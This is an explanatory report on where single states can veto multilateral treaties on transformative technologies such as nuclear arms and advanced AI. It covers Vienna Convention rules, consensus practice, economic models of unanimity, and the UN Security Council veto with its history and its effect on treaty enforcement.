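# Vetoes and Unanimity in Treaties on Transformative Technologies, and Ways to Make Treaties Without Them

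## How a treaty is made and where one state can stop it

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, and a multilateral treaty is one between three or more states. States have used multilateral treaties to restrict nuclear weapons, landmines and the arms trade, and many governments now want one on weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human control. There are also proposals for treaties on advanced AI in general. A transformative technology is one that can change the distribution of power or the safety of the whole world, and the standard examples are nuclear energy and advanced AI.

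There is no world legislature to regulate transformative technologies by majority vote, so states have to agree. At several points in the making of a treaty, one state may have a veto, the power to stop what all the others support. Most of these vetoes come from the rules of the conference that negotiates the text or from the closing clauses of the text itself, and sometimes they come only from the importance of the state that refuses. They have little to do with the better-known veto in the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a decision.

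The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the general law of treaties. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in a treaty database, describes it as a codification of customary law. Customary law binds states through settled practice, so the convention matters even for states that never joined it. Most of its procedural rules are defaults, which apply only where the negotiators have not agreed on something else. Negotiators very often choose their own rules instead, and many vetoes come from those rules.

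### Unanimity, consensus and majority

Four voting rules recur throughout this report, and an example with ten states shows how they differ. Suppose nine states want a text and the tenth dislikes it but stays silent or, if there is a vote, abstains. The text fails under unanimity, which requires every state to vote in favour. It passes under consensus, which is a decision without a vote and requires only that no state formally object. If the tenth state does object, the text fails under consensus too, but it passes by nine to one under a qualified majority (a fixed share above half, commonly two thirds). Now suppose five states vote for the text, three vote against and two abstain. Abstentions do not count as votes under the usual UN practice, so the text has five votes out of eight. That is less than two thirds, so the text would pass only under a simple majority.

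Diplomats take the difference between consensus and unanimity seriously. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper by two officials of the UN's disarmament office, describes a 2018 conference on the illicit trade in small arms at which two states objected to paragraphs on ammunition. The conference voted on those paragraphs separately. It then adopted the whole document by 98 votes to none, which was unanimous but not, in the strictest sense, a consensus.

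The chair judges whether consensus exists. InforMEA, an information portal on environmental treaties, describes that judgement as a subjective assessment of the sense of the meeting. The chair's discretion has limits, though. When North Korea, Iran and Syria formally objected to the draft Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, some delegations argued that support was overwhelming enough to count as consensus, but the conference president ruled that it was not.

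A state can also join a consensus without agreeing with the whole text. It lets the text through and then puts its reservations on the record, or "dissociates" itself from parts of it, as the United States did in July 2025 with four paragraphs of a UN report on cyber security. A lone objection, in turn, is weak evidence that only one state objects, because, as Ebo and Prizeman observe, a delegation that breaks consensus can give cover to others that share its view and would rather not say so.

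### The mandate to negotiate

Treaty talks begin with a negotiating mandate, which is a decision to negotiate on a given subject. The rule for making that decision depends on the forum.

The UN General Assembly can open treaty negotiations by a vote in which each of its 193 member states has one vote. Important questions require two thirds of the members present and voting, and other questions require a simple majority. The Assembly used this procedure to convene the conference that produced the Vienna Convention, adopting a resolution in December 1966. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing UN forum in Geneva for negotiating arms treaties, decides everything by consensus, including its own programme of work. Its members disagree about which treaty to negotiate first, and it has not held a substantive negotiation for more than 25 years.

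The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also decide by consensus. When they met in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, but others, including the United States, Russia and Israel, were opposed. The Express Tribune (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, reports that the meeting ended with a pledge to develop rules within two years and left open whether they would be binding. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure had already forced some formal sessions to be cancelled. Refusing at this stage probably does a state less harm than refusing later, because there is no text yet that it can be seen to reject.

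A permanent member of the Security Council cannot use its veto there to stop other states from meeting, drafting and signing a treaty. The veto only prevents the Council from acting, and the Council does not make treaties. Under Article 6 of the Vienna Convention, every state has the capacity to conclude treaties, and nothing in the convention makes that capacity depend on the Council's approval.

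No state has a veto in the General Assembly either. The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* records that in May 2026 the Assembly adopted a climate resolution by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, and that the United States and Russia both voted against it. The Assembly can also convene a conference to negotiate a treaty over the same opposition, as it did for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose 2017 negotiations no nuclear-weapon state attended.

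States can also negotiate a treaty entirely outside the UN. Norway convened the 1997 conference on banning anti-personnel mines under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus proved impossible. The host state of such a conference customarily acts as the treaty's depositary, which keeps the original text and the record of states' formal acts under the treaty. The Secretary-General is the depositary for most treaties made within the UN.

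### Drafting and adoption

The first draft often comes from a smaller or more expert body. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, prepared the draft of the Vienna Convention. On newer disarmament questions, groups of governmental experts tend to do the preparatory work. They advise the Secretary-General and, by established practice, make recommendations only if every member agrees. Ebo and Prizeman note cases where a single expert prevented agreement on a substantive report. Such a block has no legal effect on a later treaty, but it can delay one by years if the states that want it are waiting for the report before they ask for a mandate.

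Adoption comes next. The United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines it as the formal act that settles the form and content of the proposed text. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention has two rules for it:

- In general, adoption takes the consent of all the states that took part in drawing up the text.
- At an international conference, it takes two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority decides to apply a different rule.

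Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the general rule is that all the participating states must agree to adopt a treaty's text, which makes sense when there are only a few of them. At a large conference, the default is a two-thirds majority, so one state cannot block the text alone. The International Law Commission had drafted a stricter rule requiring two thirds of all the states participating in the conference, which would have made an abstention count the same as a vote against. The final wording counts only the states that vote. The conference adopted the convention itself in May 1969 even though France, a permanent member of the Security Council, voted against it and the Soviet Union abstained.

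Under the last clause of the conference rule, two thirds of the states can decide to work by consensus, and from then on any state at the conference can block the text. Article 5 has a similar effect for treaties adopted inside an international organisation, since it leaves the organisation's own rules in place. States therefore choose a consensus rule for a treaty conference, or inherit it from the forum in which they decided to meet, rather than having it imposed by international law.

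States can sometimes get around a consensus rule by taking a treaty to another forum. After three states objected to the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within weeks by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Many conferences instead start with rules that let them vote if they try for consensus and fail. The review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, have such a rule, with a 48-hour pause before any vote on substance. They have never used it to adopt a decision, because most states think an outcome without consensus would be politically weak.

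### Signature, ratification and entry into force

Adopting a treaty's text does not bind any state. Each state then decides for itself whether to join, and from this point a refusal usually keeps out only the state that refuses, while the others can go ahead.

Signature usually comes first. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that under most multilateral treaties, signing does not oblige a state to carry out the treaty. However, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that never signed can generally still join later in a single step called accession.

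Ratification is the act by which a state formally accepts the treaty as binding, normally by depositing a signed instrument with the depositary. Many constitutions require the national legislature to vote first, but that vote has no international effect until the government deposits the instrument. There is generally no deadline, so a government that dislikes a treaty it has signed can leave it unratified indefinitely without rejecting it.

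A state may also ratify with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that state. Usually each of the other parties decides for itself whether to accept the reservation or object to it. But under Article 20 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a reservation needs the acceptance of every party if few states negotiated the treaty and each agreed only on condition that all of it would apply to every party. A treaty between the two or three leading powers in some technology could well fall under this rule.

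Ratifications take effect only once the treaty itself enters into force. Article 24 lets the treaty set how and when that happens. If the treaty doesn't say, it enters into force only after all the negotiating states have consented, which gives each of them a veto. Drafters nearly always replace this default with a threshold, and the United Nations handbook gives examples. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed any six states, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed any sixty. No single state can hold up a treaty that requires only a certain number of states. The 2006 agreement on tropical timber required twelve producer governments holding at least 60 per cent of the producers' votes, and set a similar test for consumers, so a large producer counted for more than a small one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by every state listed in its second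 annex, so any of those states can block the whole treaty by not ratifying it.

Article 25 lets willing states avoid some of the delay by applying a treaty, or part of one, provisionally before it enters into force. The treaty must provide for this, or the negotiating states must agree to it in some other way. Provisional application does not bind unwilling states, and a state that has begun it can end it by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, unless they have arranged otherwise.

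Even after a treaty enters into force, it cannot create duties or rights for an outside state without that state's consent, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. For duties, Article 35 requires the state to accept expressly in writing. A majority of states, however large, therefore cannot use a treaty to impose duties on a non-party. However, Article 38 recognizes that a treaty rule can bind outside states if it becomes customary law.

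### Amendment, enforcement and withdrawal

Technology changes faster than treaty texts, so the rule for amendment may matter as much as the rule for adoption. Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, which also applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise, gives all the contracting states the right to take part in deciding on a proposed amendment and in negotiating it. One state's refusal does not stop the amendment, but the amendment does not bind that state. The amended text can then apply among the states that accepted it, while the old text still applies between them and the rest. In an arms treaty, exempting one state may have much the same effect as blocking the amendment.

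Treaties can depart from this in either direction. Some provide that an amendment, once in force, binds all parties, including those that opposed it. Others let an amendment take effect after a set period unless a party objects, so the parties don't have to ratify it, but any one of them can block it.

When a party breaks a treaty, Article 60 allows the other parties to suspend or terminate it collectively, but only by unanimous agreement. The violator is excluded from that decision, but a single party friendly to it can block a joint response. Parties can also respond individually. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator, and if the breach radically changes the position of every party, any of them except the violator may suspend its own performance. This last provision applies most obviously to arms control. Suspension releases the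 other parties from their promises but does not make the violator keep its own. Treaties and their agencies tend to rely on the Security Council for coercion, which any permanent member can veto.

If a treaty has a withdrawal clause, the other parties cannot stop a state that follows it from leaving. If there is no such clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Otherwise, a state needs the consent of all the parties to leave, so any one of them can legally block its exit. The UN Secretary-General has taken the view that these rules apply to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. A powerful state is unlikely to accept needing every party's consent to leave a treaty on a technology it depends on. A withdrawal clause lets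 a state withdraw its consent even after every other stage of the treaty has succeeded.

### Formal and practical vetoes

Nearly all the vetoes described so far are formal, meaning that a rule gives one state the power to stop a decision and a different rule would take that power away. A state has a practical veto if the treaty would achieve little without it, whatever the voting rule. States often have both kinds of veto, but they can have one without the other. North Korea, Iran and Syria had a formal veto over the Arms Trade Treaty at the 2013 conference, but lost it when the text moved to the General Assembly. The nuclear-weapon states had no formal veto over the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. It passed by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention, but France told the Assembly some months later that the treaty would not lead to the dismantling of any weapons.

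France was an interested party, but Ebo and Prizeman make a similar point more neutrally. They argue that measures on the possession of nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that possess them, and that without it adherence is likely to stay limited in practice. They think majority procedures are more promising for humanitarian rules on the conduct of war, where broad endorsement may be worth having even if some military powers stay away. So a practical veto is a matter of degree and depends on the treaty's purpose. A ban that aims to make a weapon disreputable can begin without the weapon's main owners, but a limit on the world's total stock of something cannot do much without the states that hold most of it.

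The best argument for keeping formal vetoes is that they help keep important states in the negotiations. Consensus in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has kept militarily important states at the talks, including some that doubt the need for any new rules. A majority vote would remove their formal veto, but they could still obstruct a treaty by refusing to join it, and they might stop attending. But consensus gives the same blocking power to every participant, including those whose absence would hardly matter.

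| Point of veto | Who decides, and by what rule | What one refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating mandate | The forum: by vote in the General Assembly, by consensus in the main Geneva disarmament bodies | Nothing in the Assembly; blocks the talks in a consensus forum |
| Adoption | The conference: two thirds, unless it chooses another rule | Nothing under two thirds; blocks the text under consensus |
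| Ratification | Each state for itself | Keeps that state out |
| Entry into force | The treaty's own threshold; failing that, all negotiating states | Blocks the treaty if the threshold names that state, or if there is no threshold |
| Amendment | The treaty's own rule; failing that, each party for itself | Usually exempts that state; blocks the change where any objection is fatal |
| Enforcement | The other parties unanimously, or the Security Council | Blocks joint suspension; a permanent member can block the Council |
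| Withdrawal | The treaty's own clause; failing that, usually all parties | Cannot stop an exit under a clause; can block one that needs everyone's consent |
| Practical veto, at any stage | No rule | Leaves a treaty without a state it needs |

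## What unanimity protects and what it costs

Governments choose the voting rules of their own conferences, so they could avoid most formal vetoes, yet they keep granting vetoes to one another. The usual argument for doing so has three premises:

1. International law binds a state only if the state consents.
2. A majority can vote for rules whose costs fall mainly on the minority.
3. A state that loses the vote will not comply.

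If all of this is true, a treaty adopted over a state's objection will not legally bind that state, will treat it unfairly, or will not change what it does, so the negotiators may as well keep talking until everyone agrees.

### How well the premises hold up

The premise about consent is close to accurate as a statement of law. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that the rules binding on states "emanate from their own free will". There are exceptions, such as binding decisions of the UN Security Council, but Guzman (2012), whose law review article *Against Consent* attacks the consent requirement, finds them all marginal. Still, the premise falls well short of justifying a unanimity rule. A state's right not to ratify already protects its own freedom of action. A veto over the text also lets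 it decide what other states may agree among themselves, which needs a further justification.

Unanimity can protect a minority from rules made to suit the majority. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock give an example in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a book about how citizens would choose a constitution. In its chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, many owners drill into a shared pool of oil. An owner with unusually modern equipment wants a limit on drilling, because everyone else's wells drain the pool. But a simple majority would probably set quotas to suit older equipment, and only a unanimity rule would fully protect the modern driller. A state that leads in some technology has much the same reason to fear a treaty on it if a majority can set the terms.

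The drillers, however, have to obey the quota after the vote, while a state outvoted at a treaty conference can stay out of the treaty. The argument therefore applies fully only where a vote binds the losers, as with amendments that bind every party. It also leaves out the failure to remove a harm, which Buchanan and Tullock count as a cost too. A veto does not protect the majority from the conduct of the state that uses it.

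Guzman argues that a rule can be worth having even if states often break it. War crimes occur in nearly every significant conflict, but prohibiting them is still worthwhile if it makes them rarer. Consent does not guarantee compliance either. Developing countries accepted TRIPs, the 1994 agreement on intellectual property, because they could not join the World Trade Organization without it, and compliance has been a major problem ever since.

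Guzman concedes in a footnote that reciprocity, where each state complies only as long as the others do, is more likely when states have consented. He mentions some arms control agreements as examples. This matters for transformative technologies because a government is unlikely to keep to a limit on its arsenal that its main rival has rejected, whereas it might well stop attacking hospitals whatever the rival does. So the premise about compliance looks weak for rules on conduct and fairly strong for mutual limits.

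### Buchanan and Tullock's two cost curves

Buchanan and Tullock did not conclude that groups should always decide unanimously. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the chapter that contains their model, looks at the choice from the point of view of one person in a group of N people. The person has to choose how many of them, n, must agree before the group can act, and expects two kinds of cost:

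- The external cost, C(n), is the expected harm from decisions that others take against the person's interests. It is highest when any single member can act for the whole group. It falls as n rises and reaches zero when n = N, because nobody willingly accepts a loss that they can prevent.
- The decision cost, D(n), is the time and effort of reaching agreement, together with the value of good bargains that the group never manages to strike. It rises with n, and very steeply as n approaches N.

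The best rule is the n that minimizes C(n) + D(n), where requiring one more person's agreement would reduce expected harm by about as much as it would increase the burden of bargaining. Without that burden, only C would matter and the best rule would always be unanimity, so the model's whole case for majority voting depends on bargaining being a burden. The model also gives a simple majority no special status, and Buchanan and Tullock see little reason to prefer 51 per cent to 49.

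D rises so steeply near unanimity because of strategic bargaining. If a group of 100 needs 60 votes and one member asks for too much, the others can seek another member's vote instead. If it needs all 100, no member can be replaced, so each can hold out for most of the gain. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the book, gives the example of towns where any 20 per cent of nearby property owners could stop a change in the permitted use of a plot. Persuading 80 per cent of the owners is much easier than persuading all of them, because no single owner's consent is essential.

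The model also explains why people might want a veto on some subjects and not on others. Where a decision could take away something a person owns, C stays high until n is almost N, and the person may prefer no collective decision to one made under a weaker rule. For ordinary public services, the best n is lower. Governments seem to regard their weapons much as people regard their property, which would help to explain why the Geneva disarmament forums decide by consensus while the General Assembly votes on many other subjects.

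But the model assumes that people choose the rule without knowing whether they will later be in the majority or the minority, and that there are no obvious permanent coalitions. These assumptions fit treaties badly, because a nuclear-armed state knows which side it will be on when the subject is nuclear disarmament. Buchanan and Tullock themselves say that a dominant group acting from purely economic motives would never choose rules that gave everyone else an equal part. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why powerful states demand vetoes than for finding a rule that all states would accept. It also assumes that the decision binds the whole group, but a state can stay out of a treaty it voted against. This makes its C lower than a citizen's, so the best majority for adopting a text should be smaller than the best majority for an amendment that binds everyone.

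### Holdouts, delay and large numbers

Guzman makes a similar argument about international law, using the example of a state whose industry pollutes its neighbour. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that stricter rules would cost the polluter 10 and benefit the neighbour 15. Together, the two states would gain 5. Economists call this a Kaldor–Hicks improvement because the winners gain more than the losers lose. But the polluter would be worse off, so it will refuse. A consent requirement lets through only Pareto improvements, which leave nobody worse off.

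The neighbour could solve the problem by paying the polluter 12, which would leave both better off. But states find such payments hard to arrange, and the difficulty grows with the number of states involved. Twenty-three states negotiated the original General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade after the Second World War. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, began in 1995 with 128 members, and the round of trade talks that opened in 2001 still showed no sign of agreement when Guzman wrote. When states do reach agreement, they have often done so by weakening the text.

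Unanimity is hard to reach among that many states, even when each is very likely to agree. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also has 128 parties. If each independently accepts a text with probability 0.99, the chance that all accept it is 0.99^128, or about 0.28. The text fails almost three times in four, although on average only one or two states refuse. If adoption instead required two-thirds of all the parties, or 86 states, the text would fail only if at least 43 refused, which is practically impossible. If the probability for each state falls to 0.9, the chance of unanimity is about one in 720,000, but a two-thirds majority is still nearly certain.

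Real states follow allies and regional groups rather than deciding independently, which makes unanimity likelier than the calculation suggests. If the 128 states formed eight blocs and every member voted with its bloc's leader, the probability of unanimity would be 0.99^8, or about 0.92. Most of the risk usually comes from a few governments with strong reasons to object, and diplomats can bargain with them directly. The probability also depends on the voting rule, because a state that would accept a text under majority voting may refuse it under unanimity in the hope of a concession. So 0.28 is not a forecast for any real conference, but it shows that unanimity can fail often even when each state is unlikely to refuse.

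### The least ambitious programme

A reluctant state may prefer weakening a text to blocking it. In a 1980 study of fisheries management, the political scientist Arild Underdal called the result the law of the least ambitious programme. He assumed that a decision needs the agreement of all significant parties, that each acts rationally on the consequences it expects, and that each cares only about its own gains. If the parties also consider the proposal purely on its merits, with no side deals, collective action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

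Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), accept that this logic is common but think it applies less widely than many scholars suppose. Underdal himself later restricted it to pivotal parties, those an agreement cannot do without. Hovi and Sprinz point out that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force after the United States repudiated it. The United States therefore had no formal veto, though as a very large emitter it may still have had a practical one.

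Unanimity is also less common in formal rules than the law would suggest. In a database of international environmental regimes, unanimity and consensus made up 47 per cent of the formal decision rules but 79 per cent of the rules that states used in practice. Qualified majorities made up 22 per cent of the formal rules but 8 per cent of those used in practice. States apparently often could vote but choose not to, though the threat of a vote may still make a holdout more flexible.

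The effect of unanimity also depends on what happens if talks fail. Underdal had in mind states with no existing agreement, which go back to acting individually. Once a regulation exists, failure to agree usually leaves it in place, so unanimity favours whoever likes the regulation most. In 1996 and 1997, governments led by the United Kingdom tried to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice. They needed every member state's agreement and could not get it, so the court kept its powers. Unanimity could protect an existing strict treaty in the same way, provided that the states that dislike it cannot simply withdraw.

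The order of votes can decide the outcome. Suppose two states, A and B, each have a veto, and both prefer either of two reforms to none. A prefers the strict reform and B the mild one. If they vote on the strict reform first, B can safely veto it, because A will then accept the mild reform rather than get nothing. If they vote on the mild reform first, A can veto it for the same reason and get the strict one.

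A country can also find it uncomfortable to use its veto alone. When the members of the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, the United Kingdom was the most reluctant. The others compensated the countries that had sided with it until it stood alone, and it eventually made concessions even though the decision required unanimity.

### Veto players

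*Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) offers a more general theory, developed mainly for national politics. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The winset is the set of outcomes that can replace the status quo. Under unanimity, it contains only the outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. When the winset is small, large changes are impossible, a condition Tsebelis calls policy stability. The winset is likely to be small when there are many veto players, when their preferences are far apart and when each is internally united.

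Suppose five states are negotiating a limit on an activity that is currently unrestricted. On a scale of strictness where 0 means no limit, they will accept at most 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. If all five are veto players, the winset runs from just above 0 to 2. Adding a sixth veto player that would accept at most 6 leaves the winset unchanged, while adding one that would accept at most 1 halves it. An extra veto player can never make the winset larger. A national legislature is also a veto player if the government needs its approval to ratify.

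The outcome within the winset depends on who controls the proposals. If a state that wants strict limits can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose 2. A state that wants weak limits might propose 1, and the others would accept if they thought it better than nothing. For these five states, the law of the least ambitious programme gives the strictest treaty that unanimity can produce, and the actual treaty may be weaker.

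Tsebelis declines to say whether policy stability is good, because that depends on whether one likes the status quo. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, a paper on political institutions, describes a widespread view that more veto players make a commitment firmer but harder to adapt. This trade-off is awkward for a treaty on a fast-moving technology, because its parties want to be sure that a rival cannot easily loosen the rules but will also need to update them.

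### The legal debate over consent

Guzman's remedy is to rely less on consent. He wants states to give more weight to soft law, meaning norms that are not legally binding, from international organisations and tribunals, and to expect more compliance with it. He treats the European Union as evidence that states can accept decisions without unanimity. As the EU's membership grew, the Treaty of Lisbon widened the use of qualified majority voting in 2009. But EU members agreed to that change unanimously, by treaty, and their decades of shared institutions gave them much more reason to trust a majority than military rivals have.

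Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, examines whether international law is moving away from consent in antitrust, climate change and terrorism financing. He finds that the law has kept much of its consensual character, but that states increasingly bypass it through informal and unilateral measures, in which consent plays a smaller part and there is often a pronounced hierarchy. If he is right, the likely alternative to unanimity is more control by the most powerful states, rather than majority rule among equal ones.

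Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”* (2014), doubt that much has been lost with the decline of consent. In their view, consent never greatly restrained powerful states, and for weak ones it was often a formality. They cite the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who likened the consent of most states to clicking "I Agree" on a software company's terms. The TRIPs agreement may be an example. On a reading that Guzman sets out, rich countries gave trade concessions in exchange for poorer countries' consent. On another, rich countries replaced the old trading system with a new one that included TRIPs, so poorer countries could no longer choose to keep things as they were.

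Benvenisti and Downs also see some benefit in a more open use of power, because it has forced powerful states to give reasons for their policies. They expect even the strongest states to keep needing formal treaties for problems such as climate change and deep-sea mining.

This exchange makes it harder to defend unanimity as a protection for weak states, though Krisch's evidence is a reason to be careful about what replaces it. The exchange also gives little encouragement to a majority that hopes to outvote a great power, because a state powerful enough to bypass other states' consent can also withhold its own. The majority then has to work out how much it could achieve without that state.

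### When it pays to go ahead without a holdout

In an invented example, five states will accept a strictness of at most 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 respectively. Each state joins any treaty no stricter than its limit. A treaty's score is its strictness multiplied by the percentage of the activity that it covers. In one version, each state has 20 per cent of the activity. In the other, the most reluctant state has 60 per cent and the rest have 10 per cent each.

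| Strictness of the treaty | States that join | Score with equal shares | Score if the most reluctant state has 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 4 | 320 | 160 |
| 5 | 3 | 300 | 150 |
| 7 | 2 | 280 | 140 |
| 9 | 1 | 180 | 90 |

When states have equal shares of the activity, unanimity produces a treaty at 2 that scores 200. A treaty at 5 that only three states join scores 300, and a treaty at 4 that leaves out only the most reluctant state scores slightly more. When the most reluctant state has 60 per cent of the activity, the treaty at 5 scores 150 and no treaty without that state reaches 200, so the weak treaty that everyone accepts is the best available.

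These results arise because leaving out a holdout raises the score only when its share of the activity is small compared with the gain in strictness. Suppose unanimity gives a strictness of s, and leaving out one holdout with a share h of the activity allows a higher strictness t. Leaving it out raises the score only if t(1 − h) > s, or equivalently if h < 1 − s/t. Raising the strictness from 2 to 4 is therefore worthwhile only if the holdout has less than half of the activity, and raising it from 4 to 5 only if it has less than a fifth.

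The score is crude. If the activity moves to states outside the treaty, the stricter treaties are worth less than the table suggests. The score also treats harm as proportional to the amount of uncontrolled activity, but if one state could cause a global disaster with the technology, leaving even 10 per cent uncovered might defeat the treaty's purpose. On the other hand, the score undervalues a treaty that makes a weapon disreputable among states that never join.

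It also leaves out side payments, which could produce a better result than either a weak treaty or a partial one. If the other four states could compensate the one with 60 per cent of the activity for accepting a strictness of 4, the treaty would cover all the activity and score 400.

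## The veto in the UN Security Council

States that make a treaty without a holdout cannot impose it on that holdout. The UN Security Council can impose obligations on any UN member, because all 193 members agreed in Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. This makes it the obvious body to enforce a treaty on a dangerous technology, but each of its five permanent members can veto its decisions. These five own nearly all nuclear weapons and include the United States and China, which lead the world in AI.

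### What Article 27 requires

The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Article 27 of the Charter gives each member one vote and has two main rules:

- On procedural matters, such as adding an item to the agenda, any nine votes carry a decision.
- On all other matters, a decision needs nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

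In the Council's practice, a permanent member blocks a decision only by voting against it, not by abstaining or staying away. The words about concurring votes seem to require all five permanent members to vote in favour. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, finds the Council's interpretation far from obvious and notes that one early commentator assumed the opposite. That interpretation allowed the Council to pass resolutions on the Korean War in June and July 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings.

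A permanent member can defeat a draft resolution by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members vote in favour. Abstaining does not have this effect, so a draft with nine votes passes even if all five permanent members abstain. The five cannot pass a resolution by themselves, since they need the votes of four elected members, and any seven members can stop one by withholding their votes.

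Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers sanctions and military force. A permanent member accused of breaking an arms treaty might therefore have to abstain on a call for negotiations, but it could veto sanctions against itself. The Council has rarely insisted on even this limited duty. In February 2022, eleven members supported a draft resolution that deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Russia vetoed it.

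The Charter does not say who decides whether a matter is procedural. In 1945, the great powers announced that the veto also applied to this preliminary question, so a permanent member could first veto treating a matter as procedural and then veto the decision itself. According to James, no such vote has taken place since 1959.

### From the League of Nations to San Francisco

The Security Council's voting rule replaced a much more restrictive one. Under Article V of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, nearly all decisions required the agreement of every member at the meeting. By James's count, this gave a veto to up to 15 members in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, it vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion and later left the League.

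President Woodrow Wilson had hoped that a veto would reassure the US Senate. But senators objected to Article X, under which members agreed to protect one another's territory, because it seemed to bind the country without a further vote. The treaty won a majority in the Senate but not the necessary two thirds, and the United States never joined the League of Nations.

American officials began planning a replacement for the League of Nations during the Second World War. In December 1943, Secretary of State Cordell Hull sent President Franklin Roosevelt a plan that required a simple majority on procedure and a two-thirds majority on most other subjects. For disputes and the use of force, it offered a choice between a three-quarters majority and unanimity among the permanent members. There were to be four permanent members at that stage, and France was not one of them. The plan also required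 a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on it, which the Soviet Union rejected outright.

James argues that the leaders of all four powers wanted a veto in nearly all cases and differed over whether a state could use it in a dispute it was party to. Popular accounts often hold instead that Stalin forced the veto on Roosevelt. The Soviet Union had the most to fear from abstaining, since it would have few friends on the Council, while the United States and the United Kingdom could expect to win most votes anyway. But in January 1945 Roosevelt was also worrying about what would happen if a quarrel with Mexico came before the Council and the United States had no vote. At Yalta the next month, the Allied leaders agreed on the compromise now in Article 27.

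About fifty delegations met in San Francisco that April to complete the Charter, and many of the smaller states disliked the veto. Herbert Evatt of Australia suggested requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion. He could accept a veto over military action, because the great powers would do the fighting, but he objected to "a veto on a talking match". The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then announced that the veto should cover even the discussion of a dispute. Harry Hopkins, an American envoy, raised this in Moscow on 6 June with Stalin, who agreed to drop the demand.

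The great powers made few other concessions. Senator Tom Connally, one of the US delegates, ripped up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the other delegations to show what would happen if they defeated the veto. The committee approved the voting rule by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

Connally argued that the United States should be able to refuse because it would supply most of the resources and manpower. President Harry Truman later wrote that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement without a veto. The Senate consented to the Charter, which included the veto, by 89 votes to 2.

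James thinks that the number of vetoes could easily have been different, but that there would have been no UN without vetoes for at least the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. This supports the view that formal vetoes help keep powerful states in an institution. Yet within a year of the UN's founding, the US delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an exception under which no state could veto punishment for violating an atomic energy treaty.

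### Where the veto touches a treaty on technology

The veto matters to a technology treaty mostly after the treaty is in force. Before the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force against a violator, it must find under Article 39 of the Charter that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A permanent member can veto that finding, or any measure that follows, to protect itself or an ally.

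The veto can block action on violations that inspectorates report. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, can refer a country to the Council by majority vote, and no permanent member can veto the referral. In February 2006, the board referred Iran by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions, and by December the permanent members had agreed on sanctions. The board referred North Korea in February 2003, but the Council imposed its main sanctions only after the country tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions, although thirteen members voted for it.

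A veto can also end an investigation that depends on the Council for its mandate. In 2015, the Council set up a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty body for chemical disarmament, to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in 2017 Russia vetoed its renewal. The following year, the organisation's member states voted 82 to 24 to have its own staff assign responsibility. A treaty body that can decide by majority can therefore investigate despite a veto in the Council, but sanctions that bind every state remain subject to the veto.

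Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a veto could restore sanctions instead of blocking them. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, allowed a participant to complain of a serious breach. The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained in August 2025. A draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, and the sanctions returned in September.

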